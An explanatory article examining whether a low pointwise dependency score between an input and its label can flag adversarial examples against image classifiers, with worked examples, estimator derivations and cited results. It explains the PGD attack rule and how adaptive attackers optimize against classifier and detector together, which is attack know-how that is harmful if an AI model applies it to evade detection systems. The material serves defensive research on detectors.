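# Flagging adversarial inputs by the low pointwise dependency between input and label

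## Adversarial inputs and the proposal to check their labels

The pointwise dependency between an input (such as a photograph) and a label (such as "cat") is how many times more often the two occur together than they would if they were unrelated. In *Neural Methods for Point-wise Dependency Estimation*, Tsai, Zhao and colleagues (2020) suggested treating an input as tampered with if it has a low pointwise dependency with its label. They made the suggestion in a single sentence and never tested it on tampered inputs. Most of the evidence on whether it would work comes from other researchers, who tested detectors that use similar scores.

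The systems under attack are classifiers, programs that take an input and return one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an e-mail. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from a large set of labelled inputs. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that people still see an altered image as a member of its original class. Researchers had shown such attacks on spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks.

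Real attackers can use much cruder methods than researchers do. NIST describes a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing the changes.

In the research literature the attacker nearly always computes the change. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, give the update rule of a standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), which in simplified notation is:

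new x = Π( x + δ · sign(∇L) )

The loss L measures how far the classifier's output is from the true label. Its gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The attack moves each value a small step δ in the direction that increases the loss. The operation Π then pulls back any value that has moved too far from the original image. The attack repeats both operations, often dozens of times.

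Researchers decide in advance how far an input may be changed, and this limit is called the perturbation budget. A common budget for colour images is 8/255, which means that no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8. Other budgets limit the overall size of the change and let a few pixels change a lot. A result at one budget does not carry over to a larger budget or to one of another type.

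A detector decides whether to trust the classifier's label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines it as a classifier with one extra output, "reject". Under the paper's strict standard, a detector succeeds on an input only if it labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within the budget. Rejecting a clean input counts as an error, since otherwise a detector that rejected everything would be perfect.

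### Pointwise dependency on a small table

The formula for pointwise dependency is

r(x,y) = p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))

where p(x,y) is the probability that input x and label y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each on its own. If the two are independent, p(x,y) equals p(x)p(y) and the ratio is 1.

Suppose that people have labelled 100 photographs and made a few slips:

| | Label "cat" | Label "dog" | Total |
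|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photo | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Dog photo | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Cats appear in 40% of the photos, and 60% of the photos carry the label "dog". If labels had nothing to do with pictures, 24 of the 100 would be cat photos with the label "dog" (0.4 × 0.6 × 100). The table has 2. The pointwise dependency of that pair is therefore 2/24, or about 0.083. The same sum for every cell gives:

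| Pair | Expected if independent | Observed | Pointwise dependency | PMI (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photo, "cat" | 16 | 38 | 2.38 | 1.25 |
| Cat photo, "dog" | 24 | 2 | 0.083 | −3.58 |
| Dog photo, "cat" | 24 | 2 | 0.083 | −3.58 |
| Dog photo, "dog" | 36 | 58 | 1.61 | 0.69 |

The last column is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of pointwise dependency, here in base 2. Mohammad and Hirst also use base 2 in *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* and credit the formula to Robert Fano's 1961 work. Taking the logarithm changes the neutral value from 1 to 0, so a negative PMI means that the pair occurs less often than it would by chance. The order of the pairs stays the same, so a detector can use either number, provided its threshold is on the same scale.

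Mutual information (MI) is the average of PMI over all pairs, each weighted by how often it occurs. For this table it is 0.38 × 1.25 + 0.02 × (−3.58) + 0.02 × (−3.58) + 0.58 × 0.69, or about 0.73 bits. Fano used the name "mutual information" for the pointwise quantity, but in current usage MI describes a whole distribution, so a single photograph has no MI. The four wrong labels lower the average by only 0.14 bits. MI can therefore be high even when a few pairs have very low PMI, and finding those pairs requires the pointwise score. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) also uses mutual information, but between a prediction and the model's parameters, which measures the model's uncertainty.

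Counting works for this table because it has only two kinds of input. Two real photographs are almost never identical, so real data requires estimating the ratio instead. The 2020 paper is mainly about training neural networks to do this.

### The suggestion of 2020

In the paper's Broader Impact section, a closing statement on how the work might help or harm, Tsai and colleagues give detecting adversarial samples as an example of a benefit. They propose estimating the dependency "between data and label" and say that pairs with low dependency "can be regarded as adversarial samples". They do not specify a threshold or an attack, or estimate how often the rule would be wrong. They also note that somebody could misuse the same scores to pick out records that are closely tied to a private attribute.

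An attacker alters a picture of a cat until the classifier returns "dog", but the picture still shows a cat. In the table, a cat photo paired with "dog" scores 0.083. The altered picture should score about as low, so the detector should reject it. The more clearly the picture shows a cat, the worse "dog" fits and the easier the attack should be to catch.

The check works only if the estimator still responds to the altered picture as a picture of a cat, and this condition is the weak point of the idea. If the alteration misleads the estimator in the same way as the classifier, the pair gets a score of about 1.61, like an ordinary dog photo labeled "dog", and passes.

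Tsai and colleagues tested their estimators on three other tasks. They estimated MI between artificial variables whose exact MI is known. They trained image networks without labels, so that two views of the same image would have a higher dependency than views of different images. They also matched the sound of a word to its written form. In each trial, the estimator scored one audio feature (a list of numbers that represents how the word sounds) against five candidate text features, and the correct candidate scored highest in 96.24% of trials.

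Of the three tasks, matching is the closest to detection, because it checks whether two things belong together. In one of the failures that Tsai and colleagues report, the audio and text for "elbowing" have an estimated PMI of −8.22, even though they belong together. A detector that flagged every negative score would have rejected this pair.

The supplement comes closer still, with a case study on finding "adversarial" samples in a dataset. Tsai and colleagues estimated the PMI between the audio and text features of each of the 32,622 words in their training set. The average was 8.37, and 147 words, about 0.45%, had a negative PMI. They call these words adversarial and observe that some end in "ly" or "s". But no attacker had altered the data, and the pairs were audio and text, with no class labels. Nobody had marked in advance which words were faulty, so the study has no detection rate.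 The estimator had also been trained on the words it scored. It is hard to conclude more from the study than that PMI can be used to sort a dataset for oddities.

The reviewers of *Neural Methods for Point-wise Dependency Estimation* (2020) do not seem to have regarded adversarial detection as part of the paper's contribution. The four reviews published by NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, discuss its three main tasks, and none mentions detection.

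### Whose label?

The phrase "between data and label" leaves open where the label comes from, and the answer changes the problem.

When a classifier is in use, the label to check must be the one that the target classifier (the model under attack) has just assigned. Checking the true label would not reveal the attack, even if somebody knew that label, because an altered cat picture still fits "cat" well. The attacker alters the input so that the classifier assigns the wrong label, which NIST calls an evasion attack.

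The other setting is the training set, before any model has learned from it. Here the label comes from the dataset, and it may be wrong because an annotator made a mistake or because someone deliberately inserted a wrong label. NIST calls deliberate tampering at this stage poisoning. In *Detecting Mislabeled and Corrupted Data via Pointwise Mutual Information*, Yang and Weng (2025) replaced some of the labels in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with random wrong ones. They then scored each image-label pair by estimating how much it adds to the overall MI. The mislabelled digits consistently had negative scores.

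That result is encouraging for cleaning datasets, but it is weak evidence about detecting evasion, because the images were intact and nobody had chosen them to produce a misleading score. Poisoning is not always this easy to detect either. NIST also describes clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker has no control over the labels and manipulates only the inputs. The label may then be reasonable for the picture, so a dependency score would give much less indication of the attack.

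### What the attacker knows, and how to score a detector

An unaware attacker fools the target classifier while ignoring the detector. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and looks for an alteration that gets past both. Against a detector based on pointwise dependency, this means, for example, altering a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog" and the picture's estimated dependency with "dog" is also high. The adaptive attacker optimizes for both goals within the same perturbation budget as the unaware one.

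Success against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector is a much weaker result than success against one who does. According to NIST, the field has a history of publishing defences after fairly weak tests and then seeing stronger attacks break them, and new defences need testing against strong adaptive attacks. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far train their detector on examples that fool only the classifier, but their final evaluation uses attacks on the classifier and detector together.

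A detector usually gives each input a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold its operator chooses. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs it flags, and recall is the share of adversarial inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so recall means little without the false positive rate. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial input a higher suspicion score than a random legitimate one. Random guessing gives 0.5, or 50%.

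*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a second network, the verifier, and rejects an input when the verifier gives a low probability to the label that the target classifier assigned. This is close to the 2020 proposal, since dividing that probability by the label's overall frequency would give an estimate of pointwise dependency. The paper tests the detector on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, against an adaptive attacker with a budget of 8/255. The AUROC was 79.1%, but at a false positive rate of 5%, which means rejecting one legitimate image in twenty, the detector caught only 38.8% of attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 21.5%.

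AUROC can also fall below 50%. In the same experiments, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked a simple detector that rejects inputs on which the classifier has low confidence, and its AUROC was 2.7%. The attack had made the classifier more confident on the altered images than on nearly all the clean ones.

The false positive rate matters most when attacks are rare. If 100 inputs in 100,000 are adversarial, a detector with the verifier's recall of 38.8% at a 5% false positive rate would catch about 39 attacks and flag about 5,000 legitimate inputs. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged inputs would be adversarial.

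## What the exact dependency score can and cannot show

A detector based on pointwise dependency could fail because its estimates are bad, or because even a perfect estimate would not reveal the attack. To isolate the second possibility, suppose we know the true distribution of inputs and labels and can compute r(x,y) exactly. The remaining limits follow from a few lines of algebra.

### Other forms of the ratio

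Write p(y|x) for the probability of label y given the input x (the posterior), and p(x|y) for the probability of the input among inputs of class y. The joint probability p(x,y) equals p(y|x)p(x), and it also equals p(x|y)p(y). Putting each product into the definition and cancelling gives

r(x,y) = p(y|x) / p(y) = p(x|y) / p(x)

In the first form, the score is the factor by which the input makes the label more or less likely than usual. In the second, it is the factor by which the input is more common in class y than in the data as a whole.

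A probability cannot exceed 1, so r(x,y) cannot exceed 1/p(y). This ceiling is higher for rarer labels. In the example of 100 labelled photographs, it is 1.67 for "dog" and 2.5 for "cat". A cat photo labelled "cat" scored 2.38, close to the ceiling for that label.

Multiplying each score by the frequency of its label and adding up over all labels gives a second identity:

Σ p(y) r(x,y) = Σ p(y|x) = 1

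For a cat photo in the same example, the sum is 0.4 × 2.375 + 0.6 × 0.083, or 0.95 + 0.05, which equals 1. The weighted average of any input's scores is always exactly 1, so at least one label must have a score of 1 or more. This holds for a bicycle, a page of text or random noise as well as for a cat. The exact score can therefore show that an input fits one label worse than another, but not that it belongs to none of the classes.

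Dividing by p(x) removes any information about how unusual the input is. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and an input that is nearly impossible in all of them, with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ among cats and 10⁻⁵³ in each of the other nine classes. Its score with "cat" is about 9.9, almost the maximum of 10, because the score depends only on how much more likely the input is among cats than in the other classes, which here is a factor of a thousand. A detector that uses p(x|y) alone would still register that the input is unusual.

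In one of their training methods, Tsai and colleagues use the weaker condition that the estimated ratio must average 1 over all independent pairs of inputs and labels. Learned estimators don't have to satisfy the identity for each input.

### Equal and unequal classes

With ten equally common classes, p(y) is 0.1 and the score is ten times the posterior. An input with a posterior of 0.95 for its label scores 9.5. If the input gives no information about its class, every label has a posterior of 0.1 and a score of 1.

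A threshold on the score is then a threshold on the posterior. Rejecting every pair with a score below 1 means rejecting every label whose true probability is below 10%. The most probable of ten labels always has a probability of at least 10%, so this detector can reject only when the target classifier has returned another label. It also accepts some wrong labels. For example, a smudged digit that is a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.3 has a score of 3 with the label "9". Raising the threshold to 5 would reject that label, but also every legitimate input whose correct label has a posterior below one half.

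Unequal class frequencies cause more trouble. Suppose 99% of the files reaching a virus scanner are benign and 1% are malware, and one file has a 30% probability of being malware.

| Label | Share of all files | Probability for this file | r | Highest possible r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 0.01 | 0.30 | 30 | 100 |
| Benign | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.01 |

For files like this one, a classifier that returns the more probable label will output "benign" and be right seven times in ten. A detector with a threshold of 1 rejects that label but would accept "malware", the less probable label, because its score is 30.

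The arithmetic is correct. The file is thirty times as likely to be malware as the average file, and an analyst may well want to look at it. But that ratio doesn't show whether the label is probably wrong. The score for "benign" falls below 1 for every file whose probability of being malware is above 1%, and it can never rise above 1.01, so a threshold of 2 would always reject the label "benign".

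Using a separate threshold for each label fixes this. To reject a label whenever its posterior is below one half, the operator sets the threshold at 0.5/p(y), which is 0.505 for "benign" and 50 for "malware". The file in the table then passes as benign and would fail as malware. But among inputs with the same assigned label, r is the posterior times a constant, so both scores rank the inputs in the same order. Dividing by p(y) therefore affects only comparisons between labels, and an operator who sets each label's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate for that label gets the same detector from either score.

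### Inputs that never occur naturally

If p(x) is zero, p(x,y) is also zero, and the ratio is 0/0. Tsai and colleagues define pointwise dependency for pairs drawn from the joint distribution, so their definition covers only inputs that can occur.

Many accounts place adversarial examples outside that range. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes them as essentially out-of-distribution because they do not come from the natural data distribution. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes natural images as a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. In this picture, each step of a standard attack moves the image partly along the surface, towards images of the target class, and partly off it.

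Cameras add noise, so almost any pattern of pixels may have some tiny probability, in which case the ratio would exist. But both numbers in the ratio would be too small to measure, and no dataset would contain similar inputs. A learned estimator's output for such an image would therefore depend on how it extrapolates.

A more helpful approach is to widen the distribution to include altered images with the labels people would give them. Nearly everybody would call the altered cat a cat, so p(dog|x) is close to zero and the exact score is low enough to flag the attack. This reading is probably what makes the 2020 suggestion attractive. But an estimator learns from natural pairs, which do not determine how people would label altered images.

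### The target classifier's own score

A neural classifier already contains an estimate of pointwise dependency. The network computes a logit n(x)_y for each label y. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy, the average of −log(softmax probability of the correct label).

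Qin, Kim and Gedeon (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax with Cross-Entropy*, start from a known lower bound on mutual information. For any function f,

MI ≥ average of log [ exp f(x,y) / mean over labels y′ of exp f(x,y′) ]

where the mean weights each label by its frequency. Now let f be the logit. If there are M equally common classes, the mean in the denominator is the sum divided by M, and the bracket becomes M times the softmax probability. The bound is then log M minus the cross-entropy, so training a classifier in the usual way also pushes up the lower bound on MI. For a single pair, the same expression estimates PMI:

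PMI(x,y) ≈ n(x)_y − log Σ exp n(x)_y′ + log M

With ten classes and a softmax probability of 0.95, this is log 9.5, as in the example above. The raw logit can't be used instead, because adding 5 to all the logits of an input raises each logit by 5 but leaves the softmax probabilities and the PMI estimate unchanged. A proof in the later workshop version, *Neural Network Classifier as Mutual Information Evaluator* (2021), does set the ideal logit equal to PMI, but it fixes the free constant by making the exponentials of the logits average 1.

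To check the result, Qin and colleagues trained classifiers on five overlapping clusters of artificial points. With equal clusters, the softmax estimate of MI was 0.99 in one dimension and 1.54 in ten, while a calculation from the known densities gave 1.03 and 1.60. For unequal classes, they propose a corrected softmax that weights each term in the denominator by the frequency of its class. On unequal clusters, the corrected estimate was closer to the known-density value than the ordinary softmax estimate was in one and two dimensions, but further from it in five and ten. These estimates are all averages over many pairs, so they are only indirect evidence about the score of a single pair.

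When all M classes are equally common, the target classifier's own estimate of r is its confidence multiplied by M. An attacker who wants the label "dog" changes the image to lower −log(softmax probability of "dog"), which is the same as raising the estimated PMI between the image and "dog". The standard targeted attack is therefore a search for the image with the highest estimated r for the attacker's label. The classifier also returns its most probable label, which always has a softmax probability of at least 1/M. The estimated r for that label is never below 1, whether or not anybody has altered the image, so a threshold of 1 would reject nothing. A higher threshold would give the confidence-based detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far defeated.

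A useful detector needs a second estimator that gives different results from the target classifier on altered images. If the second estimator satisfies the identity above, a low score for "dog" implies a score above 1 for some other label. The estimator is then effectively a second classifier, and the detector works only to the extent that the attack does not also fool the estimator.

### Altered images as training data

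The 2020 suggestion is based on the intuition that a cat picture altered to get the label "dog" still has nothing to do with dogs. In the best-known challenge to that intuition, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the alteration often adds patterns that actually occur with the wrong label.

A feature here is any function f that assigns a number to an input. In a two-class problem with labels +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning it predicts the label. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on untouched data, but small changes to the input can reverse what it predicts. Such features mostly look like noise to people.

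The main experiment has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on labelled images.
2. For each training image, choose a target label and compute a small alteration that makes the classifier return it.
3. Store the altered image with the target label in place of the true one.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these pairs only.
5. Test the new classifier on untouched images with their correct labels.

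To a person, the labels in the step 4 training set look wrong. If the alterations were meaningless, the new classifier should do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

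In the last row, every image of a given class gets the same wrong label, so all the cats might be labeled "deer". The visible content then perfectly predicts the wrong label, and a classifier that relied on it would get nearly every test image wrong. The new classifier reached 43.7% accuracy, so it learned a good deal from the alterations despite the visible content.

The row with random targets is weaker evidence. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy there. In reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that with random labels, a robust feature starts out uncorrelated with the label, so even a very small change from the attack creates a small positive correlation that the new classifier can learn from. With fixed targets, robust features start out strongly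 correlated with the original class, and a small change cannot reverse that.

Other experiments have reproduced the fixed-target result, though its size varies. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 33.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fixed targets and 62.0% with random targets. Nakkiran obtained 23.7% and 33.2% with two types of perturbation budget. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) extends the experiment to five sets of medical images with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy was 59.24% on tissue images, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on pneumonia X-rays, compared with 50% for guessing. These medical experiments used random targets, so Goh's objection applies to their figures too.

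### What this implies about true dependency

A pattern that predicts "dog" on untouched photographs is more common in photographs of dogs than in photographs in general, so its pointwise dependency with "dog" is above 1. An attack that adds the pattern to a cat picture therefore adds real statistical evidence for the wrong label.

The whole picture can still have a low dependency with "dog", because the cat's shape remains as evidence for "cat". In a hypothetical example, cats and dogs are equally common, the shape makes "cat" nine times as likely as "dog", and the fine pattern makes "dog" four times as likely as "cat". If the two cues are independent within each class, the odds are 9 to 4 for "cat". The posterior of "dog" is then 4/13 and its score is 0.62, so a threshold of 1 catches the attack. If the fine pattern instead favours "dog" by 19 to 1, the posterior is 19/28 and the score is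 1.36, so the attack passes.

The relabelling experiment cannot establish which case is typical, because it shows that the fine patterns are informative by themselves but does not compare them with the visible content of the same image. Mouton and colleagues provide a partial comparison on the tissue images. A model that relied mainly on robust features reached 76.08%, compared with 59.24% for a model trained on non-robust features alone and 88.55% for a model that could use both. Visible content therefore predicted the label better on natural images. But an attacker may make a fine pattern far stronger than it is in nature, and may combine it with a shape that it never accompanies, which again produces inputs with a p(x) of zero.

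A learned estimator of pointwise dependency learns from natural pairs, where the exact ratio depends on every pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people cannot see. An estimator that ignored those invisible patterns would be less accurate. Making an estimator more accurate on natural pairs may therefore make it easier to mislead with altered data.

This dependency is also specific to a particular distribution and can disappear outside it. When Mouton and colleagues blurred the medical images, added noise or changed their contrast, the accuracy of the models trained only on non-robust features mostly fell to slightly above chance.

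### Attacks that do not carry over to a second model

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. The attack searches for an alteration that makes the target classifier return the wrong label while ten other networks trained for the same task still return the right one. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it fooled the target classifier 98.6% of the time. A freshly trained network not used in the attack gave the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time. A classifier trained on these images, with fixed targets, scored 2.5% on the normal test set, so it had learned the visible content and almost nothing else.

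Engstrom and colleagues accept this. They say that they never claimed that all adversarial examples arise from useful features, and the original paper already allowed for other causes. Some explanations place the cause inside the network, as the title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) indicates. (Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has neurons.)

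The proposed detector would work very well against attacks like Nakkiran's, since almost any independently trained estimator would disagree with the target classifier, but an attacker has no reason to use them. In the same experiments, the standard attack also gave the fresh network the same wrong label 52.1% of the time at 8/255 and 82.5% under a budget on the overall size of the change. If the second estimator were another network of the same type, a detector that compared the two labels would miss that share of attacks, even though the attacker had not tried to evade it.

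Crawford and colleagues measured how the mix of the two kinds of attack depends on the size of the change. They trained four more copies of the target network from different random starting points and compared the copies' average output on each image before and after the attack. On their scale, 1 is the typical difference between clean images of the two classes concerned, and a value near 0 means that the attack exploits a quirk of one network. Among successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, 39.6% had a value below 0.1 at a budget of 3/255, compared with 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Nearly every successful attack at 8/255, the most common budget in the literature, therefore also shifted the output of the other copies. Crawford and colleagues regard the two kinds of attack as the ends of a continuous range.

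The second estimator might do better if it were trained differently. Li and colleagues took non-robust features from an ordinary classifier and tested whether they helped models that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image or removing noise from it. They measured accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieves on natural images. For the worst of four learning methods, this ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Attacks transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods.

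Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts rather than real features. This is not convincing as an argument about pointwise dependency, because a pattern that predicts labels on new natural images has a dependency above 1, whichever training methods can exploit it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which also makes them harder to dismiss as artefacts. Li and colleagues' result is still useful as practical advice, because an estimator trained by a different method from the target classifier is more likely to disagree with it on adversarial inputs.

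### The cost of a more robust second opinion

Another option is adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered images paired with their correct labels. Crawford and colleagues estimated the average change needed to alter the features that a CIFAR-10 model relies on. Their estimate was about 3/255 for ordinary models and 13/255 for adversarially trained ones, so a budget of 8/255 is usually large enough to alter the features of an ordinary model but usually too small for an adversarially trained one.

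The drawback is more disagreement on ordinary images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard network, which correctly classified 76.15% of the 50,000 unaltered ImageNet validation photographs, with adversarially trained versions of the same design.

| Budget in adversarial training (overall size of change) | Only the standard network right | Only the robust network right |
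|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.61% | 4.63% |
| 1.0 | 10.00% | 4.28% |
| 3.0 | 16.93% | 3.61% |

Suppose the standard network is the target classifier and a detector rejects its label whenever the robust network prefers another. The middle column then shows false alarms, where the detector rejects a correct label, and the last column shows mistakes that it catches. At a budget of 1.0, the detector would reject 13% of the photographs that the target classifier had labelled correctly. With stronger adversarial training, the detector raises more false alarms and catches fewer of the classifier's mistakes.

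Zhang and colleagues read the last column as evidence that fine patterns can contradict the true label even in natural photographs. When they filtered the fine detail out of those images, the standard network labelled 31.8% of them correctly. Any change to the images would probably produce some of that recovery, since the group contains only images that the network had got wrong. Trimming 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group, but a similar number of new ones replaced them. That would also happen if many of these images were borderline cases.

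A detector that uses a threshold on r can be less strict than one that compares labels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, equally common in the validation set, so a score of 1 corresponds to a posterior of only 0.1%. The robust network could give another label a higher probability and still give the assigned label a score far above 1. A threshold of 1 would therefore avoid many of the false alarms, but an attacker would only need to raise the robust network's probability for the wrong label to 0.1%.

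## Estimating the score and building a detector from it

Tsai and colleagues describe several ways to train a neural network to estimate pointwise dependency. With unlimited data, they would all give the same ratio, but in practice some are much less stable than others. Some related methods produce scores that a detector cannot compare between inputs.

### Avoiding the densities

Estimating p(x,y), p(x) and p(y) separately and then dividing is difficult for images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and estimating the probability of a particular combination is much harder than sorting images into ten classes. Division also makes the errors worse. If the numerator is 20% too high and the denominator 20% too low, the ratio is 50% too high. *A density ratio framework for evaluating the utility of synthetic data* (2024) makes the same point and cites simulations in which estimating the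 ratio directly usually worked better than dividing two estimated densities, especially with many variables.

Tsai and colleagues also reject an approach that avoids p(x) by estimating p(y|x) and p(y) with separate models. They argue that p(y) is hard to estimate, which is true if y is a sound or a sentence. If y is a class label, counting how often each label occurs gives an estimate of p(y), so this approach would also work for classification. The methods below are useful here mainly because they provide the second estimator that the detector needs.

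### Telling real pairs from shuffled pairs

All the methods compare real input-label pairs from the dataset with shuffled pairs, made by randomly reassigning the labels among the inputs. Shuffling removes any connection between input and label but doesn't change how often each occurs, so the shuffled pairs follow p(x)p(y). The pointwise dependency of a pair is the ratio of its frequency among the real pairs to its frequency among the shuffled ones.

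The probabilistic classifier method trains a network to tell the two collections apart. Its output h(x,y) is the estimated probability that the pair is real, and training maximizes

average of log h over real pairs + average of log(1 − h) over shuffled pairs

Suppose a pair has density p among the real pairs and q among the shuffled ones. Its contribution to the objective is p log h + q log(1 − h), which is highest at h = p/(p + q). Rearranging gives h/(1 − h) = p/q, which is the ratio we want. If the network trains on a pool with more shuffled pairs than real ones, the result needs a correction:

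r(x,y) = (number of shuffled pairs / number of real pairs) × h / (1 − h)

| Network output h | r with equal numbers | r with four shuffled pairs per real pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Even a perfect network would not output 1 in this task, because shuffling sometimes gives an input its correct label by chance. With 1,000 real and 1,000 shuffled pairs from ten equally common classes and no labelling mistakes, the real pairs include 100 cat photos labelled "cat". The shuffled pairs also include 100 cat photos, about ten of which get the label "cat". Of the 110 cat photos labelled "cat", 100 are from real pairs, so the ideal output is 100/110, or 10/11. This corresponds to r = 10, the maximum for ten balanced classes.

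Near that maximum, small errors in the output change the ratio a lot. An output of 0.90 gives r = 9, but 0.91 gives 10.1, which is impossible. The ratio changes less in absolute terms at low scores, where outputs of 0.05 and 0.06 give 0.053 and 0.064. This suits a detector, which mostly needs to separate low scores from middling ones.

The second method uses a bound based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. Here the network outputs an unrestricted number f(x,y), and training maximizes

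average of −softplus(−f) over real pairs − average of softplus(f) over shuffled pairs

where softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). The best f is log r, the PMI. Tsai and colleagues show that this is the probabilistic classifier in another notation: if h is the sigmoid of f, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), the two objectives are identical. An output of h = 0.9 corresponds to f = 2.2, which is log 9. The only practical difference is numerical, because standard software has a well-tested routine for the classifier version.

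### Density matching and least squares

Density matching treats eᶠ p(x)p(y) as a model of the joint distribution and minimizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the model, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true and the modelled probability. This is equivalent to maximizing the average of f over real pairs while keeping the average of eᶠ over shuffled pairs at exactly 1. Without this constraint, the network could increase f without limit. The exact ratios for the 100 labelled photographs satisfy it: 0.16 × 2.375 + 0.24 × 0.083 + 0.24 × 0.083 + 0.36 × 1.61 = 1.

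It is hard to make a network meet such a condition exactly, so Tsai and colleagues use two approximations. One subtracts λ(average of eᶠ − 1) from the objective, with an ideal λ of 1. The other subtracts η(log of the average of eᶠ)², with η set to 1 in their experiments. The first is the older NWJ bound (named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan) with f shifted by 1.

Density matching can fail with a finite sample. *Existence of Direct Density Ratio Estimators* (2025) proves that for a simple model, in which log r is a weighted sum of fixed features, the objective sometimes has no optimum and the weights grow without limit. This happens when the average feature vector of the first sample is not a weighted average of the feature vectors in the second. An easy safeguard with class labels is to pair every input with every label instead of one random label, so that each real pair also appears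 in the comparison set.

Density-ratio fitting trains a network g(x,y) to estimate r itself by least squares, so it minimizes the average of (r − g)² over shuffled pairs. The true r is unknown, but it drops out. Expanding the square gives r² − 2rg + g². The first term does not depend on the network. In the second, averaging r·g over shuffled pairs gives the same result as averaging g over real pairs, because r is exactly the factor by which the two frequencies differ. Training therefore maximizes

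average of g over real pairs − ½ × average of g² over shuffled pairs

The least-squares formula contains no logarithms or exponentials, which makes training more stable. But it penalizes an error of 0.5 equally whether the true ratio is 9 or 0.05, although only the error at 0.05 is likely to change a detector's decision. The probabilistic classifier penalizes that error far more heavily than the one at 9. In the word-matching task, Tsai and colleagues' classifier-based estimator chose correctly in 96.24% of trials, compared with 92.26% for density-ratio fitting. These results fit the argument but come from a different kind of data.

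### Scores with a free constant

Two better-known methods train similar networks but leave part of the score undetermined. The Donsker-Varadhan bound, which the MINE estimator uses, is tightest when the network outputs log r plus any constant. In contrastive training, which many models that match images to text also use, the network learns to pick the correct y for each x from a batch. Adding the same number to all the scores for one input doesn't change their ranking or the gaps between them, so the ideal output is log r + c(x), where c(x) can differ for every input.

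| Method | Ideal output |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic classifier (equal numbers) | r / (1 + r) |
| Jensen-Shannon bound | log r |
| Density matching | log r |
| Density-ratio fitting | r |
| Donsker-Varadhan bound | log r + one constant |
| Contrastive training | log r + c(x) |

A single constant added to every score is harmless if the operator sets the threshold from the scores of clean data, since the threshold moves by the same amount. An unknown c(x) can cause errors because it varies with the input. For example, an altered cat picture could have a high score with "dog" only because all its scores are high. Subtracting a suitable average over the labels removes c(x), as it does with raw logits.

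### The benchmark on Gaussian data

For their benchmark with known MI, Tsai and colleagues drew x and y from 20-dimensional Gaussian distributions, with correlation ρ between each component of x and the matching component of y. The exact MI is −10 log(1 − ρ²) nats, where log is the natural logarithm and one nat is about 1.44 bits. In a second task they cubed y, which makes the relation nonlinear but leaves the MI unchanged. Training ran for 20,000 steps. The MI started at 2 nats and rose by 2 every 4,000 steps until it reached 10, which raised ρ from about 0.43 to 0.80. Every estimator used the same small network and a batch size of 128.

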